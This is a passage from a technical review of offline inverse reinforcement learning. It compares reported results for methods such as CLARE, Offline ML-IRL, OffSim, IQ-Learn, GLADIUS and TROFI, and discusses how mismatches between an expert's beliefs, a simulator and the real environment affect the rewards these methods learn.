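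But dilution cannot be the full explanation. Adding a million expert-level transitions should have made the mixture better to imitate, but CLARE's score fell from 841 to 623. Tuning is another possible cause, since Yue and colleagues chose the best threshold for each task. The tables may also contain errors. Zeng and colleagues report the same result for CLARE on the medium data, 841 ± 344, with 5,000 and with 10,000 steps of demonstrations, so one set of runs may appear twice.

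Even for behaviour cloning, the simplest method, scores vary widely between papers. With 10,000 expert samples on HalfCheetah, it scored 242 in Yue and colleagues' tests and 4,936 in Zeng and colleagues'. A method can look good partly because its competitors were poorly trained. The methods being compared may also be given different data. Zeng and colleagues gave behaviour cloning only the demonstrations, while Offline ML-IRL also had millions of other transitions. That comparison fairly tests whether the extra data are useful, but it does not isolate the benefit of learning a reward.

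Offline ML-IRL's advantage also depends on the task. With 5,000 steps of demonstrations, it scored best on all three HalfCheetah datasets and all three Walker2d datasets, but on none of the three Hopper datasets. On Hopper with medium data it scored 2,453, compared with 2,801 for behaviour cloning. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the six training runs, that gap is only about one standard error. The pattern across dataset sizes is more convincing. Going from one 1,000-step demonstration to ten raised behaviour cloning's score from 844 to 3,237, but Offline ML-IRL's only from 1,751 to 2,461.

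Ahn and colleagues' study is the newest of the three and used equal amounts of data for every method. OffSim or OffSim+ had the highest score in 13 of 15 cases, but the paper reports no measure of spread, and one of those wins was by only 5,274 to 5,270. Offline ML-IRL won clearly on HalfCheetah with medium and random data, by 7,677 to 5,437. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) also tests Zeng and colleagues' method, but gives it the true transition probabilities because they are difficult to estimate in high dimensions, so that comparison leaves out the effect of model error.

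These studies show that a policy trained inside a learned model can perform nearly as well as an expert on simulated robots and can beat behavioural cloning when demonstrations are scarce. The studies are too inconsistent to show how CLARE, Offline ML-IRL and OffSim would rank on a new problem. The scores also measure the policy, not the reward, and a wrong reward can still produce a good policy if errors in the reward and model cancel out or if a regulariser makes the policy copy the expert.

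Two experiments test the rewards more directly. Yue and colleagues used CLARE's reward to train a new agent in the original simulator, where errors in the learned model could not cancel errors in the reward. The agent learned well, and more steadily than one trained on the true reward. Zeng and colleagues used a reward learned with the medium-expert data to label a different log from the same robot, then trained a policy on the labelled data. This policy did about as well as one trained by running the whole method on the new log. The result is good evidence that the reward carries over to new data, but the robot's physics stayed the same and policy training again included an uncertainty penalty.

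### Fitting the model to the policies that will use it

Offline ML-IRL and CLARE fit the environment model for average accuracy on the log, then add caution to limit the damage from its errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose changing how the model is fitted. They look for the model M̂ that minimises

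max over π: |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

where V_π(M) is the return of policy π in the real environment M. An error matters under this objective only if some policy's return depends on it. For example, a model of a room with a television showing static can ignore the static, even though predicting it would improve average accuracy. An error on one crucial transition matters a great deal if a policy can visit it repeatedly.

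Nobody can check every policy, so Dann and colleagues train a critic, a network that learns to tell real next states from predicted ones for the same state and action. OffSim trains its reward and model against each other in a similar way, but here the critic takes the action as an input and its output is used only to measure model error. They then train a policy to seek out large errors, run it in the real environment, and refit the model to the data it collects. They prove that the largest difference in return is at most a constant times the total error that such a policy could find.

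On five simulated control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the most sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On a pendulum, the error in sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, a trade the objective is designed to make. But some of the improvement is due to better data, because the new method could collect more data while the standard model had only the initial data, which under-represented the sensitive regions.

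In another experiment, Dann and colleagues gave each method a million steps in the real environment, then trained new policies entirely inside the resulting models, without any pessimism. Policies trained in models built with their own method came close to the best possible real return on all four tasks, but policies from standard models failed on three. The methods had equal amounts of data here, but they still collected it differently.

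A team with only a fixed log cannot run a policy to collect the missing data. Dann and colleagues suggest reweighting the log but did not investigate this. Their guarantee depends on a coverage constant κ, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If a policy gives a certain dose on 10% of steps and that dose appears in 0.1% of logged steps, κ is at least 100. If the dose never appears in the log, there is no guarantee. For offline reinforcement learning, they propose keeping the policy close to the data, which is another form of pessimism.

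They also show that fitting a model for average accuracy can slow learning when an opponent keeps changing the policies on which the model is tested. They say this disadvantage disappears when all the data come from one fixed distribution, as in a log. The remaining benefit of using a different objective offline is that, when a model is too simple to fit everything, it can be fitted so that its errors fall where they do least harm.

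Reward learning complicates this because the objective requires a known reward, and IRL changes the reward at every update. One response is to require the model to be accurate for every bounded reward as well as every policy. The worst difference in return is then proportional to the largest difference between a policy's occupancy measures in the model and in reality, so the model can no longer leave out the television. A less demanding option is to refit the model as the reward changes, giving more weight to logged transitions that resemble the current policy's choices. In the sepsis work, this would mean giving more weight to moderate fluid doses in severe cases.

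## When the expert, the simulator and the deployment environment differ

Reweighting the logged data can make an environment model more accurate, but even a perfectly accurate model can produce the wrong reward, because experts choose actions based on what they expect to happen, and they may be mistaken. A clinician, for example, may overestimate a drug's benefit. A project with a simulator therefore has to distinguish three sets of transition dynamics: those the expert believed in, those of the simulator, and those of the deployment environment.

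### Finding the odd one out

In the crossing example, the detour is worth 8, the goal 10 and the pit −20, and the crossing succeeds 90% of the time. Suppose the expert believes that it succeeds 95% of the time. The crossing then seems worth 8.5 instead of 7, and the expert takes it on 62% of trips instead of 27%. An analyst who assumes that the expert used the real success rate infers a pit reward of −5 instead of −20. The analyst would recover −20 by using the expert's mistaken estimate of 95%.

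In this example, inferring the reward therefore requires different dynamics from training the policy. A policy trained on the correct reward with the real success rate crosses on 27% of trips and does better than the expert. A policy trained on a pit reward of −5 crosses on 62% of trips, repeating the expert's mistake.

The remedy depends on which of the three differs from the other two.

| Odd one out | Success rate believed / simulated / real | Pit reward inferred in the simulator | Remedy |
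|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's beliefs | 95% / 90% / 90% | −5 | Infer the reward with the expert's beliefs, then train in the simulator |
| Simulator | 90% / 80% / 90% | −5 | Infer the reward with dynamics estimated from the log, then correct the simulator or allow for its errors |
| Deployment environment | 95% / 95% / 90% | −20 | Keep the reward and train a new policy with the real dynamics |

The last case can arise when people give demonstrations inside the simulator, or when a hospital replaces equipment that its staff have learned to use.

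Replaying logged actions in the simulator shows whether the simulator differs from reality. The expert's beliefs are harder to check because the log does not record them. The most direct way is to ask experts to predict outcomes before they happen and compare the predictions with the records. This comparison can take a lot of data. In 100 trips, the overconfident expert crosses about 62 times and falls about six times. Even if the crossing really succeeded 95% of the time, there would be a 9% chance of at least six falls.

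It also helps to find out where the demonstrations came from. An expert who worked at another hospital or operated another robot may have had accurate beliefs about an environment that differs from the deployment environment.

### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, treat the reward, the expert's beliefs and the real dynamics as three unknowns. They choose all three to maximise

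Σ [log π(a | s) + log P(s′ | s, a)]

over the logged steps. Here π is the softmax policy of an expert who plans using the believed dynamics, P_A. The first term depends on the reward and P_A, and the second depends only on the real dynamics, P.

The algorithm starts with dynamics estimated from the recorded transitions. It then computes Q and V under the current beliefs, derives the policy, and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect each action's value. Changing a belief makes good or bad next states seem more likely, which also changes the values of earlier actions. The algorithm moves every parameter a small step in the direction that raises the total, and repeats. Herman and colleagues prove that the calculation of these effects converges, but not that the search finds the best answer.

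This approach uses the expert's choices as evidence about dynamics. If the pit's reward is known to be −20 and the expert crosses on 27% of trips, the analyst can deduce, without seeing the result of any crossing, that the expert believes the crossing succeeds 90% of the time.

Herman and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task based on a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% in the forest, so the expert had to weigh short cuts through the forest against longer routes around it. The method predicted the expert's behaviour better than standard IRL with dynamics estimated beforehand, especially with few demonstrations. Its estimate of the dynamics was also more accurate, and the advantage held on a second map.

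However, the test assumed that the expert knew the true dynamics, so P_A and P were the same. This let the recorded outcomes inform the estimate of the expert's beliefs. If P_A and P can differ freely, the outcomes provide no information about those beliefs, and both the beliefs and the reward must be inferred from the expert's actions. The experiment therefore supports using choices to improve a dynamics model, but it did not test whether the method can recover mistaken beliefs.

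### Whether behaviour can separate beliefs from rewards

There is a serious objection to recovering both from behaviour. An expert who crosses on 62% of trips values the crossing at 8.5. If q is the believed success rate and x is the pit's reward, then

10q + (1 − q)x = 8.5

A belief of 95% with a reward of −20 satisfies this equation, as do 90% with −5 and 85% with 0. Observing the same choice more times would not tell them apart. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that without some further constraint, a truly high reward looks the same as falsely optimistic beliefs.

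Observing the expert in a different choice can help separate the believed success rate from the pit's reward. Suppose a second crossing has the same pit and the same believed success rate, but its goal is worth 11. The expert takes it on 81% of trips, which implies a value of 9.45. The extra point at the goal added 0.95 to the crossing's value, so the believed success rate is 95% and the pit's reward is −20.

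This calculation is very sensitive to small errors. If the analyst records 80% instead of 81%, the same equations give a believed success rate of 89% and a pit reward of about −3. The analyst also has to know that the expert holds the same belief about both crossings.

Information from outside the demonstrations is more useful. Experts can state their forecasts, or an analyst can infer their beliefs by watching them on a task where the reward is known. Herman and colleagues cite work by Golub and colleagues, who found that knowing the reward made it possible to estimate dynamics more accurately from behaviour.

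### Assuming that the expert is accurate

Wei and colleagues instead add an assumption about how accurate the expert's beliefs are. They choose the reward and P_A to maximise the average over logged steps of

log π(a | s) + λ log P_A(s′ | s, a)

The second term rewards beliefs that predict the recorded outcomes, and λ sets its weight. The beliefs can be almost anything when λ is near zero, but must fit the records more closely as it grows. Wei and colleagues liken Herman and colleagues' method to using a λ of 0.001. This comparison suits the method's general form, but the version in the satellite-image test is equivalent to using a λ of 1.

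Their main finding is that a large λ makes the learned policy robust. With a large λ, the model is accurate along the expert's path, so the remainder described earlier is negligible and only the surrogate matters. The surrogate is the expert's total reward minus the starting state's value in the model. Changing the model does not affect the expert's total, so it can improve the fit only by lowering the starting state's value.

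The λ term prevents the model from changing much where there are records. Elsewhere, the model shifts towards whatever dynamics are worst for the policy. For example, if nobody has ever tried a second crossing, the model will tend to predict that it fails. The policy therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar actions without a separate uncertainty penalty.

Wei and colleagues also bound the difference between the policy's return and the expert's. One term in the bound is the square root of the model's error on the expert's data, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. The bound also requires a limit on how much more often the policy visits any state-action pair than the expert does, so it gives no guarantee for a policy that visits pairs the expert never does. Another term is the average negative log-probability of the expert's actions under the policy, divided by 1 − γ. If the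 expert chooses one action 27% of the time and another 73% of the time, this average is 0.58 even when the policy copies the expert perfectly. With γ = 0.99, that adds 58 to the bound, so the bound is loose at best for experts whose choices are partly random.

The first test used a five-by-five grid with 100 demonstrations. Wei and colleagues compared three values of λ with a two-stage method, which fits the dynamics and then holds them fixed. They expressed the reward as the probability that each square was the expert's target.

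| Method | Probability on the goal | Probability on the goal and its three neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 36% | 55% |
| λ = 0.001 | 21% | 51% |
| λ = 0.5 | 43% | 95% |
| λ = 10 | 41% | 93% |

All four methods gave the goal the highest reward, but the two with larger λ placed nearly all the remaining probability next to it. With smaller λ, the model predicted more diagonal moves, which the grid did not allow. Most of these moves pointed towards the goal, so the model showed the false optimism expected from the objection.

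On simulated robots with ten expert trajectories, the paper's two algorithms did better than the alternatives, including Offline ML-IRL, in six of nine settings and came very close to the best result in two more. They did clearly worse on HalfCheetah with varied data from an agent's training, perhaps because those data covered little expert behaviour and the model became too pessimistic. The more exact of the two algorithms scored higher in seven settings, but its training was less stable. The scores for the alternatives came from Zeng and colleagues' paper. Testing two algorithms also gave the new approach two chances at the best score in each setting.

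None of these tests involved an expert with mistaken beliefs, and Wei and colleagues leave biased experts to future work. Their assumption that the expert is accurate can even hide a bias. If the expert puts the probability at 95% and the records show 90%, a large λ pulls the estimated belief to 90% and the pit's reward to −5. The assumption is a sensible way to get a cautious policy, but it can't be used to learn what an overconfident expert wants.

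### Training against an adversary

If the simulator is wrong but nobody knows exactly how, one option is to train a policy that works under a range of dynamics. Viano and colleagues, whose bound on lost return appeared earlier, do this by adding an opponent. At each step, the opponent takes control with probability 1 − α and chooses the action that is worst for the learner. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

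1. Compute how often the learner and opponent together visit each state in the simulator.
2. Raise the reward of states that the expert visits more often than they do, and lower the reward of states that the expert visits less often.
3. Find the learner's best policy against the worst opponent for the new reward.

The final policy excludes the opponent's actions. In the earlier example, standard IRL learned to choose the bad action 0.5% of the time to match the expert's accidental failures. If an opponent takes control 0.5% of the time, it causes those failures instead, so the learner can always choose the good action and the loss falls to zero. In the expert's environment, the learner's policy would fail as often as the expert, while the standard IRL policy would fail about twice as often.

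The right opponent strength in this example is half the ℓ₁ distance between the two sets of dynamics. Viano and colleagues recommend the same rule when a rough estimate of the distance is available. Some of the loss remains if the opponent is too weak, and the policy becomes somewhat too cautious if it is too strong. A log can be used to estimate the distance only for the state-action pairs it covers. The opponent is also limited to the learner's actions, so it cannot reproduce a failure that no action in the simulator can cause.

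The robust method's general guarantee is weaker than that of standard IRL, with a bound about twice as large at the recommended strength, so the evidence for it comes from examples and experiments. In the grid tests described earlier, random jumps replaced up to 20% of the expert's moves and up to 10% of the learner's. As the expert's environment became noisier, returns from the robust method stayed closer to the best possible than those from standard IRL, though it sometimes did slightly worse when there was little noise. It also beat a standard method in a continuous grid.

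The main plots show results for the best of four opponent strengths, from 5% to 20%. An offline project could not identify the best strength without knowing the true reward. Viano and colleagues also measured success in the learner's own simulator, so their results apply most directly when the demonstrations come from a different environment and the simulator represents the deployment environment well.

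### Correcting the reward for the simulator's errors

Off-dynamics IRL tries to measure the difference between simulator and reality, and adjusts the reward to compensate. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Hetero-Domain*, train a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's. The reward f is part of the classifier, which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert as

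exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

For the expert's transitions, which come from the real world, they add a correction to f:

Δ(s, a, s′) = log P_sim(s′ | s, a) − log P_real(s′ | s, a)

If the crossing succeeds 80% of the time in the simulator and 90% in reality, Δ is −0.12 for reaching the goal and 0.69 for falling into the pit.

The probabilities are usually unknown, so two more classifiers estimate Δ. Both predict whether a transition came from the simulator or the real world. One uses the state, action and next state, and the other uses only the state and action. Subtracting the second classifier's log-odds from the first's removes differences in which actions were tried, leaving the difference in what happened next.

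The derivation matches f + Δ to the expert's real reward. If a transition is ten times rarer in the simulator, Δ is −2.3, so f has to be 2.3 higher than the real reward. This means f is higher where the simulator makes the expert's transitions less likely. The paper describes the opposite effect, in which demonstrations that do not exploit differences between the environments get higher rewards. Either way, f is a reward for use in the simulator, and recovering the expert's reward for the real world would require removing the correction.

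Kang and colleagues used simulated environments for both the simulator and the "real world". In a maze, the expert went around a wall that was longer in the learner's simulator. An agent trained with standard adversarial IRL lingered at the corner nearest the destination, but one trained with the corrected reward went around the wall. In two other tests, the learner's robot had disabled joints, with two disabled on HalfCheetah and four on the four-legged Ant. The method did far better than the alternatives in the maze and on Ant, and about as well on HalfCheetah. Each result came from three training runs.

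The method also needed new experience from the expert's environment, where the partly trained policy took one step for every 30 simulated steps in the maze task and every 100 in the robot tasks. A project with only logged data could train the two classifiers on that data instead, but corrections for actions missing from the log would have no sound basis. Kang and colleagues also ran policies from the maze task in the expert's environment, but they show only the paths taken, and they leave real-world transfer outside the paper's scope.

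### Using the simulator for goals and the log for actions

*Offline Imitation Learning with a Misspecified Simulator* (Jiang, Pang and Yu, 2020) avoids new real-world experience by using the simulator only to propose which states to reach next. Its method, horizon-adaptive inverse dynamics, learns a policy rather than a reusable reward. One part of the method, learned from the expert's data, predicts the expert's next action from the current state and a state up to H steps later. The other part is a policy trained in the simulator to visit sequences of states like the expert's.

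During deployment, the method copies the real state into the simulator and runs the simulator policy for H steps. A classifier picks the most expert-like state from that run, and the first part of the method chooses a real action to reach it. For example, a robot under stronger gravity might need more force to reach the same position, and the method learns how much from the expert's data.

This works if the expert's real environment and the simulator can reach some of the same states within H steps, even by different routes. An earlier method by Christiano and colleagues looked only one step ahead and trained its simulator policy without using the expert's data. Jiang and colleagues attribute its poor performance under larger mismatches to these two choices. They also train several copies of the action predictor and give less weight to target states for which the copies' predictions disagree.

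They tested four simulated robots with gravity, friction or density set to 0.5, 1.5 or 2 times its normal value. They report that their method performed better and more stably than behaviour cloning and two other combinations of simulator training and inverse dynamics. The method must run the simulator during deployment and set it to match the real state, which is much easier for a robot with joint sensors than for a patient.

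Once a reward is available, developers can also train a policy on a combination of simulated and logged data. In *Improving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Simulators*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2024) start simulated rollouts from states that resemble those in the log. They give simulated transitions little weight in states the log covers and more weight elsewhere. With gravity doubled in the simulator, their method averaged 74.5 across 12 simulated robot datasets, where 100 is roughly expert performance. The best purely offline method averaged 66.8, and training only in that simulator averaged 27.8.

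Hou and colleagues' method beat the offline alternatives on all three datasets of random behaviour, but on none of the three that included expert-level behaviour. They tested it with known rewards. It may help less with a learned reward, because it relies most on the simulator in states absent from the dataset, where a learned reward is also least reliable.

### Learning with a small budget of real trials

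If some real trials are feasible, they can reveal errors that would not appear in the log or the simulator. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) argues that a learner that cannot match the expert everywhere has to interact with the environment to find out which mistakes have serious consequences. A robot whose body differs from its demonstrator's may have this limitation.

Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) show in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* that a robot can learn from few trials. Their method, MPAIL2, starts with no trained components and learns an environment model, a reward and a policy while a real robot practises. The demonstrations contain camera images and the robot's joint positions, but no actions or rewards.

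The model compresses each observation into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change that list. Training raises the predicted reward for transitions from the demonstrations and lowers it for the robot's own transitions. To choose an action, the robot compares 512 seven-step plans, using the predicted rewards and an estimate of what will happen after each plan ends. Each episode adds data, and training then updates all the components.

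| Task | Demonstrations | Real episodes before the best version | Success of the best version | Success of the final version | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 10 | 100 | 100% | 62% | 94% |
| Picking up and placing a block | 10 | 140 | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 15 | 150 | 55% | 35% | 34% |

The robot learned to pick up and place the block in less than 40 minutes, including resets. Success on this task fell to 16% without planning and to zero without either planning or the environment model. At first the robot carried on with the demonstrated movement after missing the block, but after about ten minutes it had learned to try the grasp again, which was hard to learn from the demonstrations alone.

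These figures somewhat understate the number of trials, because Han and colleagues found the best version by testing saved versions on the robot, and the 40 minutes do not include those tests. A team that couldn't run them would get the final version, which was worse on every task. Results also varied between similar tasks. When the robot had to place the block in the opposite direction, training from scratch reached only 53%, with large differences between runs. Starting from what the robot had learned on the original task raised this to 94%, after about 90 episodes instead of 140.

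The model could not predict rewards far ahead, even on new data from its own task. Han and colleagues gave it the actions from block-pushing episodes recorded later and compared the rewards it predicted with those for the images that followed. One step ahead, the typical error was 7% of the reward's spread within an episode, and it rose to 43% seven steps ahead. Replacing the robot's action with another plausible one increased the one-step error by only about 9%, so the model's predictions depended only modestly on what the robot did. This is a concern for IRL, which must compare the consequences of different actions.

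A robot that practises can partly compensate for such errors because it replans after every step and sees what its actions really do. An offline method trains the policy on the predictions without this correction. Some of the offline methods described earlier use rollouts of 64 steps or more, but they used exact measurements of simulated robots, which are easier to predict than camera images. For a project that learns from images, the results favour short rollouts unless its own model is much more accurate.

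A team with only a log can run the same test by holding back some trajectories and measuring how the reward error grows with each step, but the test would cover only logged actions. The robot tried other actions in about 140 episodes with a half-trained policy, which showed their effects, while limits on its workspace kept it from doing damage. Intensive care has no comparable limit that would make 140 practice treatments acceptable.

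## Learning a reward without an environment model

Han and colleagues' robot predicted rewards poorly seven steps ahead, even though it kept collecting new data. Researchers who have only a log may therefore prefer not to predict future states. They can learn a value function from the demonstrations and calculate the reward from it, or score each step of the logged trajectories and pass the scored data to a standard offline reinforcement learning algorithm. Neither method needs rollouts, but both still depend on the log for information about what actions lead to.

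### IQ-Learn: calculating the reward from values

Maximum-entropy IRL normally starts with a reward and computes values from it, using Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, turn the equation round:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

For a given policy, each Q corresponds to exactly one reward, so the search for a reward can become a search for a Q. The best policy for any Q is already known, because it is exp(Q − V). This removes the inner problem of training a policy, and what remains is to maximise

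E_expert[Σ γᵗ (Q(s, a) − γV(s′))] − E[V(s₀)] − (1/4α) E_expert[Σ γᵗ r(s, a)²]

The first two terms are the earlier surrogate, with the reward written in terms of Q. The third term penalizes large rewards, and a larger α weakens the penalty.

The starting value V(s₀) equals the discounted sum of V(s) − γV(s′) along a trajectory, because all the later values cancel. Garg and colleagues found that estimating V(s₀) directly led to overfitting, so their offline version computes this sum on the expert's transitions. The γV(s′) terms then cancel too, leaving

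E_expert[Σ γᵗ (Q(s, a) − V(s))] − (1/4α) E_expert[Σ γᵗ r(s, a)²]

Q − V is the log-probability of the expert's action, so the first term is the behaviour cloning objective. Next states affect training only through the penalty on large rewards. After training, the method also uses them to calculate the reward of each transition as Q(s, a) − γV(s′). The log contains the next state for recorded transitions, but finding it for any other transition requires an environment or a model.

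In the crossing example, suppose there is no discounting and the agent can receive one reward for choosing a route and another for arriving. With a very weak penalty, IQ-Learn reproduces the expert's 27% crossing rate almost exactly and finds the smallest rewards that do so. The agent receives about 0.13 for choosing the detour and the same again for reaching its end. It receives about −0.37 for choosing the crossing and the same again for arriving, whether at the goal or in the pit.

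The policy is right, but the reward does not distinguish a goal worth 10 from a pit worth −20. If the repair considered with OffSim made the crossing completely safe, an agent with this reward would still cross on 27% of trips, while the expert would cross on 88%. No method could distinguish the goal from the pit using these choices alone. With an explicit reward function, though, an analyst can set any rewards that are already known, which is harder when the reward exists only as a difference between values. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics and do not transfer easily.

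### IQ-Learn's uneven results

Garg and colleagues tested the offline version of IQ-Learn on three small control tasks. With a single demonstration, it matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole. Their more striking results came from agents that could also practise in the simulator. On Humanoid, for example, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the next-best method. On Hopper, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward.

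Later offline comparisons are mixed. Ahn and colleagues tested IQ-Learn with 20,000 samples per dataset:

| Task and data | Behaviour cloning | IQ-Learn | Offline ML-IRL | Best policy in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 2,795 | 3,615 | 3,245 | 3,596 |
| Walker2d, expert | 2,566 | 4,749 | 4,278 | 4,944 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 2,290 | 2,051 | 10,462 | 12,174 |
| HalfCheetah, expert and random | 1 | 2 | 11,116 | 12,174 |
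| HalfCheetah, medium and random | −9 | 2 | 7,677 | 5,035 |

IQ-Learn beat Offline ML-IRL on five of the 15 datasets, all from Hopper and Walker2d. It performed very poorly on the same two HalfCheetah datasets as behaviour cloning, which fits the derivation above. This is probably because IQ-Learn treats all its data as demonstrations, so it also imitates random behaviour. Offline ML-IRL can use the same data to learn how the robot moves.

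The evidence conflicts even on small tasks. Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn clearly beat behaviour cloning on all three tasks. But *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* reports that on Lunar Lander with one demonstration, IQ-Learn reached 84% of the expert's score and behaviour cloning reached 103%.

### BiCQL-ML: alternating between values and rewards

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, keeps the reward as a separate network. The method repeats two steps:

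1. Learn Q for the current reward with conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that lowers the values of actions the data rarely contain.
2. Fit the reward to Q(s, a) − γV(s′), using logged next states.

Park explains why the second step does not simply maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions. That likelihood depends on Q, which is fixed during the step, so changing the reward would not affect it.

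This raises the question of how the method learns anything, since the second step undoes the first. If Q satisfied the Bellman equation exactly, the second step would return the old reward. The conservative penalty prevents this. With discrete states, and with each step run until it converges, one round changes the reward to

new r(s, a) = old r(s, a) + α(1 − π(a | s) / π_data(a | s))

Here α is the strength of the conservative penalty, π is the softmax policy for Q, and π_data is how often the data contain each action. If the data contain a dose 40% of the time and the policy chooses it 20% of the time, its reward rises by α/2. Learning stops when the policy matches the data. Park presents the penalty as protection against overestimated values, but it also drives the learning. The penalty applies to the whole dataset, so poor behaviour in the data affects the result.

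Park's proof of convergence assumes that each round brings any two rewards closer together. This cannot hold for unrestricted rewards. Two rewards that differ by potential shaping produce the same policy, so they receive the same update and stay the same distance apart. The method may still converge to a reward, but which one depends on the initial reward.

In tests with one demonstration, BiCQL-ML did better than the alternatives on three of four simulated robots, while ValueDICE, an earlier imitation method, was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. With ten demonstrations, the gap between the two methods narrowed. The comparison did not include IQ-Learn, the most similar method. Park trained the final policies with an online algorithm and counted environment steps, so the experiments test the learned reward rather than a fully offline process.

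### An approach from economics

Economists have long worked on a version of this problem called dynamic discrete choice. In their standard example, the manager of a bus company decides each month whether to maintain an engine or replace it, and the economist infers the costs from those decisions. Economists usually assume that the manager always picks the best option, taking into account random influences that the data do not show. With the usual distribution for these influences, the choice probabilities are the same as the softmax policy of maximum-entropy IRL.

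*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* uses this equivalence in an algorithm called GLADIUS. The expert's choices reveal only the differences between the Q-values in each state. To fix their level, the method assumes that one action in every state, the anchor action, has a known reward. It then looks for a Q that does two things:

- It makes the expert's recorded actions probable.
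- It satisfies the Bellman equation for the anchor action.

The second requirement is difficult because each logged transition shows only one of the possible next states. In the crossing example, crossing has a true value of 7 and leads to a goal worth 10 with probability 0.9 or a pit worth −20 with probability 0.1. The observed outcome differs from 7 by 3 or −27, so the average squared difference is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 729 = 81, even though every value is correct. An algorithm that minimised this average would tend to give the goal and the pit similar values.

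GLADIUS avoids this by training a second function, ζ(s, a), to predict the average of V(s′). It uses ζ to subtract the part of the error due to chance, then calculates the reward as Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a). In effect, ζ is a very small environment model that predicts a single number instead of a whole next state. Predicting one number is much easier when the state has many variables, but the prediction is useful only for the values it was trained on.

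In the bus experiment, maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage and replacement costs 5. The table gives the percentage error in the estimated rewards, averaged over the states and actions that the manager's policy visits.

| Data | GLADIUS | Offline ML-IRL, given the true dynamics | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 buses | 3.4% | 3.6% | 114% | 81% |
| 1,000 buses | 0.5% | 0.6% | 113% | 72% |
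| 1,000 buses, 100 irrelevant variables | 11% | – | 321% | 289% |

IQ-Learn's error was above 100%, which is worse than estimating zero for every reward. However, the measure counts potential shaping as an error, even though shaping does not change the best policy, and this puts IQ-Learn at a disadvantage. The anchor action also gives GLADIUS an advantage. If the anchor is replacement, as the near-perfect estimates for replacement suggest, GLADIUS was given the reward for about 43% of the test decisions. But its error on maintenance decisions alone was only about 0.5% with 1,000 buses.

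Errors are larger than average at mileages the manager rarely reaches. With 50 buses, GLADIUS estimated a maintenance cost of 13.7 at a mileage of 10, where the true cost is 10. Offline ML-IRL, which was given the linear form of the cost, estimated 9.6.

The anchor assumption suits a decision in which one option has a known reward, but it can require the analyst to already know the reward they are trying to learn. In the crossing example, the pit has only one action, so that action would have to be the anchor and the analyst would need to know the pit's reward. A wrong anchor reward changes the other rewards by potential shaping, which is harmless until the dynamics change.

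### Labelling logged trajectories

The second approach scores the logged states directly. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) designed *TROFI* for video games, where developers have large logs of play by people of varying skill. Someone ranks a sample of trajectories, and a network learns a reward for each state so that higher-ranked trajectories have higher totals. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to short segments. The network then labels every state in the log with a reward, and TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the logged actions, trains a policy on the labeled log.

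Earlier labelling methods use expert demonstrations instead of rankings. Optimal-transport labelling, by Luo and colleagues, pairs the states in a logged trajectory with those in a demonstration to minimize the total distance between paired states. A state far from its match gets a low reward. For example, if a demonstration contains blood pressures of 60, 70 and 80 and a logged patient has 60, 62 and 64, the best pairing leaves gaps of 0, 8 and 16, so the rewards are 0, −8 and −16. This simple form ignores order, so a patient whose pressure fell from 80 to 70 to 60 would match the demonstration perfectly.

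ORIL, another earlier method, trains a classifier to recognise expert-like transitions and uses its output as the reward. Jarboui and Perchet object that such methods fix the reward before training the policy, whereas IRL keeps revising it as the policy changes. Fixing the reward makes labelling simpler and more stable, but the reward isn't corrected if the policy scores well without behaving well.

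Sestini and colleagues compared several sources of reward on simulated robots. These are averages over the nine datasets for which all methods have results, where 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| TROFI, best of four versions for each dataset | 77.7 |
| True reward | 75.0 |
| TROFI, 50% of trajectories ranked | 74.6 |
| ORIL | 73.5 |
| Optimal transport | 72.9 |
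| TROFI, 5% of trajectories ranked | 72.2 |
| Same reward for every step | 35.1 |
| None (behaviour cloning) | 34.4 |
| Random reward | 26.2 |

TROFI's headline scores are higher than those from training on the true reward, but they use whichever share of ranked trajectories worked best on each dataset, which someone working offline could not know. With any fixed share, TROFI does about as well as the true reward or slightly worse, and about as well as optimal transport. That is still a good result for rankings alone, especially since 5% of a Hopper dataset can be only ten trajectories. However, the rankings came from the true returns, and people would make more mistakes in ranking.

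These scores are also weak evidence that a reward is accurate. On one Hopper dataset, a policy trained with a random reward scored 49.0, while one trained with the true reward scored 59.3, presumably because TD3+BC already imitates the logged actions. On a HalfCheetah dataset where TROFI beat the true reward, the researchers found that TROFI's learned reward made values easier to learn. Rescaling the true reward also improved the policy. A policy can therefore score higher because its reward suits the learning algorithm, even if that reward is no closer to what people want.

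### Vision-language models as judges

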